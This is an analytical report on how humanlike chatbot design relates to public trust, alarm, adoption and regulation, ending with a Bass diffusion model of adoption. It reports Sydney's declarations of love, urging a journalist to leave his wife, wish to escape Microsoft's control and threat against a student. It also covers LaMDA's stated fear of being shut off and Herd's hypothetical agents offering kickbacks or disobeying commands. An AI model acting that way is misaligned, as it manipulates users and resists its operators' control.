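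For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and her colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative US sample over 12 months. They used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the year, the average humanlikeness score rose by 34% and the average warmth score by 41%.

The metaphors and their scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. Those are substantial relationships for a single short answer, but people who already like AI will tend to choose kinder metaphors. Humanlike metaphors can also be unfriendly. Someone who calls AI a thief, for example, probably doesn't want to use it. The warmth of the imagined person may matter more than how humanlike the metaphor is.

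Pew's figure for concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so people seem to have come to see AI as more humanlike without a matching rise in general worry. The two surveys measured different things, but together they weaken the claim that seeing AI as more human automatically makes people more alarmed.

### Comparing countries

In the ten-country study, people in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil found the chatbot more humanlike than people in the United States and Germany did. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern in feelings about AI, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Taken at face value, the match suggests that finding AI humanlike goes with enthusiasm rather than alarm.

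The match is loose, though. Japan and South Korea are in Asia but had low humanlikeness ratings. Egypt had high ratings, yet Gallup found that negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones only in Egypt, the United States and Palestine. A country can also score high on both excitement and nervousness, since Ipsos found the two nearly equal worldwide and often in the same people.

Even a perfect match between countries wouldn't show what happens within a person. Imagine two countries in which people who find chatbots humanlike are 20 points more likely to be worried than people who don't:

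| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Find chatbots humanlike | 80% | 40% |
| Worried, among those who do | 40% | 70% |
| Worried, among those who don't | 20% | 50% |
| Worried overall | 36% | 58% |

People in country A see more humanness in chatbots and worry less than people in country B, even though within each country, people who see more humanness worry more. The countries differ because something else, such as a weak job market, makes everyone in country B more worried. Researchers who looked only at the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that seeing more humanness goes with less worry.

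In Gallup's survey, individual AI users tend to worry about AI less than other people, but wealthy countries with many daily users tend to worry more, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries as a whole. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people who are already anxious about other things may carry that mood over to AI, though the survey can't separate general anxiety from worry about AI. People in some countries may also choose higher numbers on rating scales, which would raise their scores for both humanlikeness and excitement.

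### Other explanations for the worry

Jobs are a strong rival to humanlike design as an explanation. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Breaking the answers down by age shows that the groups whose job expectations worsened most also became more concerned about AI in general:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
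|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 points |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

The order of the four age groups is what one would expect if fear for jobs were driving the recent changes, but four groups are far too few to prove a cause, and young people may have become gloomier about everything. This fear isn't limited to Americans. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in another 37-country survey, this one by Pew.

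Politics explains some of the recent shift in concern about AI that product changes can't easily explain. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups have access to the same chatbots, so a more humanlike ChatGPT could produce this pattern only if liberals used it more or reacted to it differently.

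YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel. But Pew's figures on AI show a smaller partisan split than YouGov's, in the same direction. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. A year later the figures were 49% and 56%. Democrats may partly be reacting to who is in power, since they have also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

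The effect of news coverage is harder to assess. According to Gault, Americans repeatedly heard from company insiders in the months before September 2026 that AI could end all life on Earth. Quinnipiac asked about human survival soon after warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported growing concern that September, but other measures hardly moved. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll and 53% in September. In February, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% seven months later.

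Both results could be right, because warnings about extinction may increase people's worry about extinction without changing what they expect from AI at work or at home. Hou and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Articles about the dangers of AI made readers more negative about its effect on society but no more likely to expect it to replace workers.

Polls are least able to separate growing capability from the other explanations. AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026 while Pew's overall figure for concern stayed flat, so people don't seem to become more worried each time a better model comes out. But a person who expects AI to take jobs is also judging what it can do. If people react to chatbots as they did to the robots in the experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, humanlike design and capability could increase alarm together. A poll with no questions about either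 would then record the result as a fear of losing jobs.

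## Public incidents and the restrictions that followed

Public incidents are easier to link to a particular product than the worries people report in polls, because the chatbot's words and the company's response are usually on record. Three incidents drew particular attention to humanlike behaviour: a Google engineer's belief that a chatbot was sentient, a Microsoft chatbot's declaration of love to a journalist, and the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

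### LaMDA

In 2022, Google was testing LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation that was not yet available to the public. Blake Lemoine, an engineer checking it for hate speech, received replies that described the model as a person afraid of being turned off. He concluded that it was sentient. In June he took his case to the Washington Post and published a transcript edited together from several conversations.

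His questions helped produce those answers. Early in the transcript, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked if that was true. A model trained to continue conversations plausibly tends to go along with such a suggestion.

Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and that the evidence was against it. The company put Lemoine on leave and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. In August it let small numbers of people try LaMDA, but only in a few narrow demonstrations.

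LaMDA was not a public product, so the incident could not affect its adoption. Public worry about AI also hardly changed, judging by Pew's surveys from 2021 and 2022. But Lemoine was asking Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, not warning people about it, and that is closer to sympathy than to alarm.

### Sydney

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Its hidden instructions included the code name Sydney. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it told him it loved him, urged him to leave his wife and said it wanted to be free of Microsoft's control. It also told a student who had published its instructions that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first.

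Microsoft blamed long conversations, which it said could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, then relaxed the limits within days. It said only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. The five-turn limit could stop long conversations from drifting into declarations of love, but it would not have removed milder humanlike behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues later found that, in other systems, much of this behaviour appears within the first five turns.

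The episode did not visibly deter people from using Bing. On 8 March, Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users and that about a third of the new version's daily users were new to Bing. Curiosity about Sydney may have attracted some of them, but a free chatbot based on a new OpenAI model was reason enough to try Bing.

American concern about AI rose sharply between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, but ChatGPT became famous in the same months, so the increase can't be attributed to Sydney.

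### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented or famous characters. The chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and some of their exchanges were romantic. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, arguing that it had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children talking.

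Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT many times. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a companion, but Raine's parents blame its humanlike features in a lawsuit, including its displays of empathy and memory for personal details. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

These cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to a suicide, partly because teenagers in distress may be more likely to confide in one. Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided what had caused the harms.

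OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI first added a warning after an hour of use and a separate model for teenagers, then announced in October 2025 that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The company explained that regulators and safety experts had asked how such conversations affect teenagers even when content filters work perfectly, which is a concern about the continuing relationship rather than particular messages.

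By the company's count, minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up a fairly small part of its audience. The Raine lawsuit may have slowed the growth in ChatGPT's weekly users, but it didn't reverse it.

### Worry about users and worry about control

People may fear that a humanlike chatbot will hurt the person talking to it, or that AI will escape human control. Sydney's messages could support both fears. Its declarations of love suggested a risk to lonely users, and its threats and talk of freedom resembled a story about a machine turning on its makers.

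The deaths belong more clearly to the first kind. Pew's measure of concern stayed almost flat from 2024 to 2026, even as the lawsuits became widely known. This is some evidence that alarm about the deaths did not spread much to AI in general, although Pew's question is about AI in daily life and might miss a change in beliefs about control.

In the experiment on news articles by Hou and colleagues, reading about the dangers of AI didn't make people worry more about jobs, which is another reason to doubt that worry about one AI risk necessarily leads to worry about others. But those articles were mainly about catastrophes, not harm to teenagers. A proper test would randomly assign people to read a report of a chatbot-related death, a report of an AI agent disobeying its operators, or neither, then ask everyone about both risks.

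Lawmakers have mostly treated catastrophic risks and companion chatbots separately. In September 2025, California passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, including loss of control, and two weeks later it passed one on companion chatbots. Also in September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes a later, broader investigation that came amid growing concern about serious risks to people. The first inquiry did not necessarily lead to the second.

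### California's first law

The link between incidents and law is clearest in California, though even there it is indirect. State senators introduced the companion chatbot bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and before Raine died. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* describes how the bill gained attention after his death and after reports that internal Meta documents depicted "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, citing "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech" (Governor of California, 2025).

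*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by having humanlike features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, and many video game characters and smart speakers. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no clear exemption, because it can act as a companion even if most people use it for something else.

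SB 243 requires three main things:

- If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking a chatbot is human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't.
- Every operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
- When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, give a reminder at least every three hours that it isn't human and that the user should take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit content.

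Most of these duties began on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains, but annual reports on crisis referrals don't start until 1 July 2027.

Notices that a chatbot is not a person are meant to prevent deception, but it is not clear that deception was the problem in the best-known case. The New York Times reported that Setzer knew his chatbot wasn't a real person, and the app displayed a message above every chat saying that the characters' words were made up. Participants in the experiment with Alex also knew it was a machine, but the friendlier version still seemed more human to them.

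### Limits on what a chatbot may claim

In 2025, Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which the privacy group EPIC describes as having more substantial limits. He feared it could end up banning minors from using chatbots at all. A year later he signed a law that goes well beyond notices. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law had broad support, including from OpenAI, and that lawmakers named it after Raine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) records a Senate vote of 39 to 0 on an earlier version.

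From 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with them:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
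- using flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often

These are humanlike cues in the strict sense, and LaMDA, Sydney and Setzer's chatbot each displayed at least one of them. Milder cues will be harder to judge. For example, a chatbot that writes "I'd hate to spoil your evening" implies an emotion without quite claiming one, and the text doesn't make clear whether a company must prevent this.

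The law also changes default settings for children. Operators must turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule is somewhat flexible for those aged 16 and over. They must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

Two hours is a generous limit for typical use. In the four-week voice trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, though the participants were adults and had been asked to talk to the chatbot for only five minutes a day. The limit seems meant to restrict the small group of children who talk to a chatbot for much of the evening.

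If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent, when that is safe, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. News summaries of the law tend to mention only the first option.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a careless design that affected 1,000 children could cost a company $5 million. Families can also sue for actual harm. Companies must undergo independent safety audits starting in 2029, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companies that make only companion apps, which are the most humanlike products.

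SB 1119 may also leave a temporary gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors without setting a separate date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the three-hour reminders would lapse in January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin. The suicide protocol and the general notice would remain.

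The new law could affect adults too. An operator that doesn't want to determine its users' ages can apply the children's protections to everyone, and some companies may find one plainer chatbot easier to run than two.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services for consultation in December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes heated discussion of the draft among Chinese AI specialists. Five government bodies issued the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as the official reasons for the measures.

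The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and education unless those services also provide such interaction. In the full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the main limits on humanlike design are:

- Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or virtual relative, and need a guardian's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14.
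- They may not cater to users so excessively that it causes dependence and damages real relationships, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service.
- They must tell users that they are talking to AI, and repeat this prominently to anyone who shows signs of dependence.
- They must remind every user about time spent after each two hours of continuous use.
- They must stop when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it.

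The last rule targets a specific social cue, a chatbot giving users a reason to stay when they say goodbye. Like the rules on dependence and catering to users, it applies to adults as well as children, so China's measures reach further than California's.

The restrictions don't treat humanlike design as bad in itself. The government encourages humanlike AI services for elderly people who want company and for children who need care, and adults can still have a virtual partner.

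Officials and state media point to heavy use by young people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% reported wanting to talk only to AI. These answers don't show that the children had stopped talking to other people, or that chatbots were the reason.

The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. Regulators can also order a provider to stop a service, and app stores must check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments. Losing access to an app store would hurt a large company far more than the fine.

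The regulator has proposed related rules for "digital humans", or computer-generated people. GDN Online reports that the draft would require prominent labels and ban virtual intimate relationships for under-18s.

### Disclosure in Europe and questions in Washington

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The article doesn't stop companies from giving a chatbot a name, a warm voice or a romantic manner, as long as users know it is AI.

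The European Commission had included a version of the duty in its first proposal for the Act in April 2021, so it wasn't a response to any of the three incidents. European regulators have also used other laws against companion apps. Italy, for example, fined Replika €5 million under data protection law (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they develop characters, make money from engagement and test for harm to children. The FTC said it was concerned that chatbots imitate human feelings and intentions, and can lead children to trust them as they would a friend. The inquiry did not limit any features, and the FTC conducted it under a power meant for studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

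The dates and targets of these measures differ a good deal:

| Measure | Start | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | 1 January 2026 | Passing as human; long sessions without a reminder, for known minors |
| China's measures | 15 July 2026 | Virtual partners and relatives for minors; design that causes dependence |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Passing as human |
| SB 1119, California | Mainly 1 July 2027 | Claims of consciousness or emotion, romance, flattery, memory and long sessions, for children |
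| FTC inquiry | September 2025 | Nothing; it gathers information |

### Early effects and objections

The clearest reaction so far came from Chinese companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that the general chatbots Doubao and Qwen began withdrawing user-created agents before the rules took effect. Tencent had already removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. The measures don't ban companions for adults, so these companies withdrew more than the text required. For a general assistant with a secondary companion feature, checking ages, collecting emergency contacts and filing safety assessments may have been more work than the feature justified.

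Many users seem to have moved to other apps. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that several other chatbots had an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and started checking identities. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, gave users three months to transfer their data to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. The reports don't include figures on how many people moved or gave up companions, so they can't show whether total use fell. If the most attached users were the ones who moved, the rules may have concentrated them in the most humanlike apps, though those apps must also follow the new limits.

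There is even less evidence about the other measures. SB 1119's main duties haven't taken effect, and the EU's duty began only in August 2026. SB 243 has been in force since January, but one state's law on companion chatbots is unlikely to change the results of a national poll. None of this evidence measures an effect on worry.

Critics think lawmakers are moving too fast. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" and argues that every new technology sets off a rush to protect children. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, and fears that age checks and blanket bans will cut children off from useful tools. She counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills, which could leave companies with duties that conflict from state to state.

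That count overstates how much law there is. The tracker in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists several 2026 bills that failed in South Dakota, Utah and Virginia, and others that passed in Tennessee.

The dispute is partly about how much evidence a restriction needs. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a related 2026 bill describes the full effects of replacing human connection with AI as unknown, but treats the reported suicides as reason enough to act. More children would use the products while lawmakers waited for a trial, but no one has tested most of the features separately, so a law passed now may restrict a harmless feature and miss a harmful one.

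### Two companies on AI that seems conscious

California's ban on telling children that a chatbot is conscious concerns an issue on which AI companies disagree. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. He sees no evidence that current systems are conscious, but he worries that people will believe they are, become attached or lose touch with reality, and campaign for AI rights at the expense of people and animals who can certainly suffer. He wants AI that always presents itself as AI and doesn't claim feelings or a wish to go on existing.

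Suleyman accepts some humanlike cues. Two months after the essay, Microsoft gave its assistant Copilot an optional animated face named Mico, which changes expression during voice conversations. His position depends on distinguishing a machine that is pleasant to talk to from one that seems to have an inner life. The experiment with Alex suggests that designers can probably separate these qualities to some extent.

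Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, on the grounds that scientists don't agree on whether AI systems could be conscious or how to find out. That August it let some Claude models end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse. The company presented this as an easy precaution in case the models' welfare matters, and also cited tests in which Claude had shown a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content.

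Suleyman thinks the greater danger is that people will care about machines that feel nothing, while Anthropic doesn't want to dismiss the possibility that a machine can be harmed. Anthropic's precaution of letting a chatbot leave abusive conversations may have a side effect Suleyman would dislike, because the chatbot can look as if it has been hurt. Chen and colleagues' tests of companion videos show that a company's message can affect how much of a mind people see in AI, but nobody has yet tested whether Anthropic's precaution has this effect.

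SB 1119 would ban chatbots from telling a child "I am conscious," but the answer "nobody knows for certain" doesn't claim consciousness, so the bill settles only part of the disagreement.

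## How the effects on adoption and alarm might net out

The safety researcher Seth Herd argued in two 2025 posts that public alarm about AI could be useful if it comes while there is still time to act on it. He expects companies to release many humanlike agents that make strange mistakes, and he thinks meeting them could lead people to take advanced AI seriously before it becomes truly dangerous.

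### Herd's case for humanlike AI

The first post, *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, starts from people's knowledge that humans can be clever, determined, unpredictable and deceptive, and that some are dangerous. Herd worries about the same traits in future AI. Someone who thinks of AI as a capable stranger with its own goals may find the idea of it seizing power less absurd than someone who thinks of it as fancy autocomplete.

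Herd expects agents to seem more human whether or not anyone encourages it. He thinks memory will contribute most, because a continuing identity depends on it, and that even a poor memory would make agents seem more human. He also expects the same agents to surprise and alarm people by drawing wrong conclusions and pursuing goals in ways that no person would.

Herd's second post, from that November, imagines a family in which the daughter has an AI friend on her phone and the mother complains about her AI "colleagues". Businesses keep giving agents tasks slightly beyond what they can do reliably, so the agents look incompetent even as they improve. If an agent offers a kickback to close a deal, it makes the news. He thinks the resulting alarm would bring more money for safety research, more pressure for regulation, and social pressure on the people who decide whether to release a dangerous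 system.

Herd is "only weakly inclined" to think that encouraging humanlike agents would do more good than harm, because the agents might speed up AI progress. He also thinks people might wrongly assume that an AI that seems humanlike is as safe as most humans, who are fairly harmless because they have social instincts that he thinks AI lacks.

His argument also depends on mistakes frightening people rather than amusing them, and he lists why they would as an open question. The robot experiments offer mixed evidence. Looking human made robots seem more threatening only when people heard that robots could outperform them, so a bumbling agent might be reassuring. But people also felt more threatened by robots that could ignore commands, so an agent that deletes the wrong files may cause more alarm if it seems to have disobeyed than if it seems to have misunderstood.

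One first-person account fits Herd's prediction. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer read arguments about AI risk for years without quite believing them, until a 2026 incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. This is one anecdote, from someone who already followed the subject closely. It is also about what the agents did, and a swarm without names or small talk might have had the same effect.

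### Affection, polarisation and timing

A reader of the first post replied that some people already love their chatbots, so more humanlike agents could make the public less aware of the risks. Herd agreed that affection would blind some people, but he expected others to notice the agents' strange behaviour and thought more evidence would move the average person closer to the truth. The lower alarm among Replika users in *Digital Companionship* is consistent with the reader's worry but doesn't show that affection caused the difference.

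Usefulness could have the same effect as affection. *The right way to talk about LLMs* quotes the writer Zack M. Davis, who argues that a philosophical argument about the next model won't turn people against a technology this helpful. The post adds that most of the fear its author sees is about jobs and low-quality AI content. If so, humanlike agents could cause plenty of alarm, with little of it about the danger that concerns Herd.

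Herd also worries that alarm will polarise people, with AI's supporters becoming more fixed in their views as everyone else shouts at them. Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that public discussion of AI has already become polarised and that exaggerated positions make it harder for people to learn about the technology. Some of this polarisation is between political parties. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties hardly differed. But majorities of both parties lacked confidence, so the gap doesn't rule out laws that both support.

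Alarm could also come too late. If companies or governments keep the most capable models private, the public may see only clumsy agents and not take them seriously while a dangerous system already exists in a laboratory. *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* says that laboratories usually have internal models perhaps months or years ahead of public ones. One reader of Herd's second post expected national security controls to widen this gap and shield the most advanced projects from public opinion. Herd agreed that the gap was crucial and that a large one would make public concern almost useless.

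Even early alarm may not lead to action. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction included it. Herd's plan depends on alarm changing what people demand from politicians, and this poll suggests that it often doesn't.

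Politicians would also need a plan for acting on public demand. *Our current big stupid* predicts a moment when 40% of people realise that AI could take over, but says hardly anyone has worked out what governments should do with that much support. Without a plan, the alarm could fade or lead to a law aimed at the wrong risk.

### How new products spread

Herd's argument depends on timing, so it helps to work out how humanlike design might affect the speed of adoption as alarm builds. Marketing researchers often describe the spread of a product with the Bass model, named after Frank Bass. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) introduced the model and tested it on eleven consumer durables. Its basic assumption is that the time at which people first buy a product depends on how many others have already bought it:

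dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted the product. It starts at 0 and approaches 1, and dF/dt is how fast it grows. The remaining share, 1 − F, adopts at the rate p + qF, where p represents independent uptake, for example by people who see an advertisement, and q represents imitation of existing users.

Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, with time in years. At launch, people who haven't yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year. Once half of the eventual adopters have adopted, imitation raises that rate to 22% a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5). It applies to the remaining half, so the product gains 11% of its eventual total per year (0.22 × 0.5). Growth later slows because few people are left to adopt, so the adoption curve is S-shaped.

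Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe many extensions of the model. One of them, from *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, multiplies growth by a factor that depends on choices such as price and advertising. Humanlike design can enter in the same way:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) × [1 + h(a − bcF)]

- h is how humanlike the product is, with 0 for a plain version and 1 for the humanlike version under comparison.
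- a is the direct boost that humanlike design gives to growth.
- b is the alarm that humanlike design adds as use spreads. A product with humanlikeness h adds hbF of alarm in total.
- c is how strongly each unit of that alarm slows growth.

The boost stays the same throughout, while the drag grows with the number of users. Humanlike design speeds up growth as long as a is larger than bcF, and slows it down once bcF is larger. The two are equal at:

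F = a ÷ (bc)

Making a product more humanlike (raising h) increases both the early boost and the later drag, but it doesn't change the level of adoption at which the boost turns into a drag. If a is larger than bc, that level is above 100%, so humanlike design never slows growth.

### An illustration with assumed values

This example assumes p = 0.03, q = 0.38, h = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4 to show how the formula behaves, and the results aren't a forecast. With these values, humanlike design makes growth 10% faster at launch. The effect falls to zero at 50% adoption, because 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5, and then turns negative, making growth almost 10% slower as adoption nears 100%.

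| Share of eventual adopters reached | Plain product | Humanlike product | Humanlike product that adds no alarm (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.55 years | 6.18 years | 5.95 years |
| 90% | 11.76 years | 11.65 years | 10.69 years |
| 99% | 17.59 years | 18.07 years | 15.99 years |

The times in the last column are the plain product's times divided by 1.1, because growth is 10% faster throughout. With alarm, the humanlike product reaches 50% about four months before the plain product but reaches 99% nearly six months after it.

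By the time humanlike design starts to slow growth, the humanlike product has built up a lead, which it keeps until about 94% adoption, almost 13 years after launch. The average person adopts it about three months earlier than they would have adopted the plain version. Even if both care only about adoption, a company that wants as many years of use as possible would therefore choose the humanlike version, while a government that wants nearly everyone to have access might choose the plain one.

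In this formula, alarm only delays adoption unless it is very strong. With the other values unchanged, growth would stop before everyone has adopted only if bc exceeded 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the example.

Mellor, Mobilia and colleagues (2015), in *Influence of Luddism on innovation diffusion*, studied a harsher possibility, in which some people reject an innovation for good. In their extension of the Bass model, people who haven't heard of the innovation can become open to it or become "Luddites", and the faster others adopt, the more Luddites there are. The following results come from their equations for a population that starts with 80% of people unaware of the innovation and 20% open to it:

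| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt in the end | 81% | 44% |
| Become Luddites | 16% | 21% |
| Never become interested | 3% | 35% |
| Would adopt in the end if nobody became a Luddite | 97% | 53% |

Mellor and colleagues conclude that Luddites severely limit an innovation that spreads quickly. In this example, though, Luddites reduce final adoption by 16 points when adoption is slow and only 9 points when it is fast. Final adoption is low in the fast case mainly because people in the model recruit others only before they adopt, so those who adopt at once have little time to spread the word. Chatbot users clearly recommend chatbots to friends, so the model gives little reason to fear that a humanlike chatbot would lose most of its market by growing too quickly. Its more useful idea is that resistance can depend on the speed of change as well as the number of users.

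### Which values have evidence behind them

The evidence is best for p and q, since 0.03 and 0.38 are about average for earlier products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of diffusion models and found that the values varied with the type of product, the country and the method of estimation, so no single pair suits every case. Estimates can also change substantially when the period fitted changes by a single year, as *The Bass Diffusion Model does not explain diffusion* found for mobile phones in six countries.

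AI has almost certainly spread faster than these averages imply. The plain version of the formula would reach about 17% of eventual adopters between ChatGPT's launch and February 2026. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots by that month. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that researchers have built few quantitative models of how AI spreads, so better values for p and q aren't readily available. Faster uptake would shorten all the times in the table, but it wouldn't change where the effect on growth switches sign, because that point doesn't depend on p or q.

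Even F is uncertain, since nobody knows how many people will eventually adopt. If every US adult does, F was 49% in February 2026. But 67% of non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. If none of them ever starts, about 66% of adults will eventually adopt, and F was 74%. In the illustration, humanlike design would be roughly neutral in the first case and already slowing growth in the second.

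The other values are guesses:

| Value | What the evidence offers |
|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | Humanlike cues can increase messages and keep people on a call, but nobody has measured their effect on the growth of a chatbot's user base |
| b = 0.5 | Studies of contact and wording mostly found no effect on societal worry, and none compared more and less humanlike chatbots |
| c = 0.4 | Some non-users cite societal worries, but surveys don't show how many would otherwise adopt |

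Pew offered non-users five reasons for avoiding chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that 60% called lack of interest a major reason, 54% privacy and 45% inaccuracy. Harm to society wasn't on the list, so the survey can't show how much it matters. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, 29% of non-users were worried about AI's broader impact on society and 37% cited distrust, so c is plausibly above zero. But people who just aren't interested in chatbots may give a worthier reason for avoiding them, and humanlike design would account for only part of non-users' worry, if any.

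Adoption figures alone can't separate b from c, because the formula contains only their product. A design that alarms people a lot but rarely puts them off could produce the same adoption curve as one that alarms people slightly but puts off everyone it alarms. Researchers would need to measure alarm directly, with polls or experiments, to tell the two apart.

The conclusion depends heavily on the guessed values of a and b. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.5, humanlike design would speed up growth until adoption reached 100%. If a were 0.05 and b stayed at 0.5, it would start to slow growth at 25% adoption. A negative b is also possible, since a friendly manner might calm people, and humanlike design would then speed up growth at every stage.

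### Cases outside the formula

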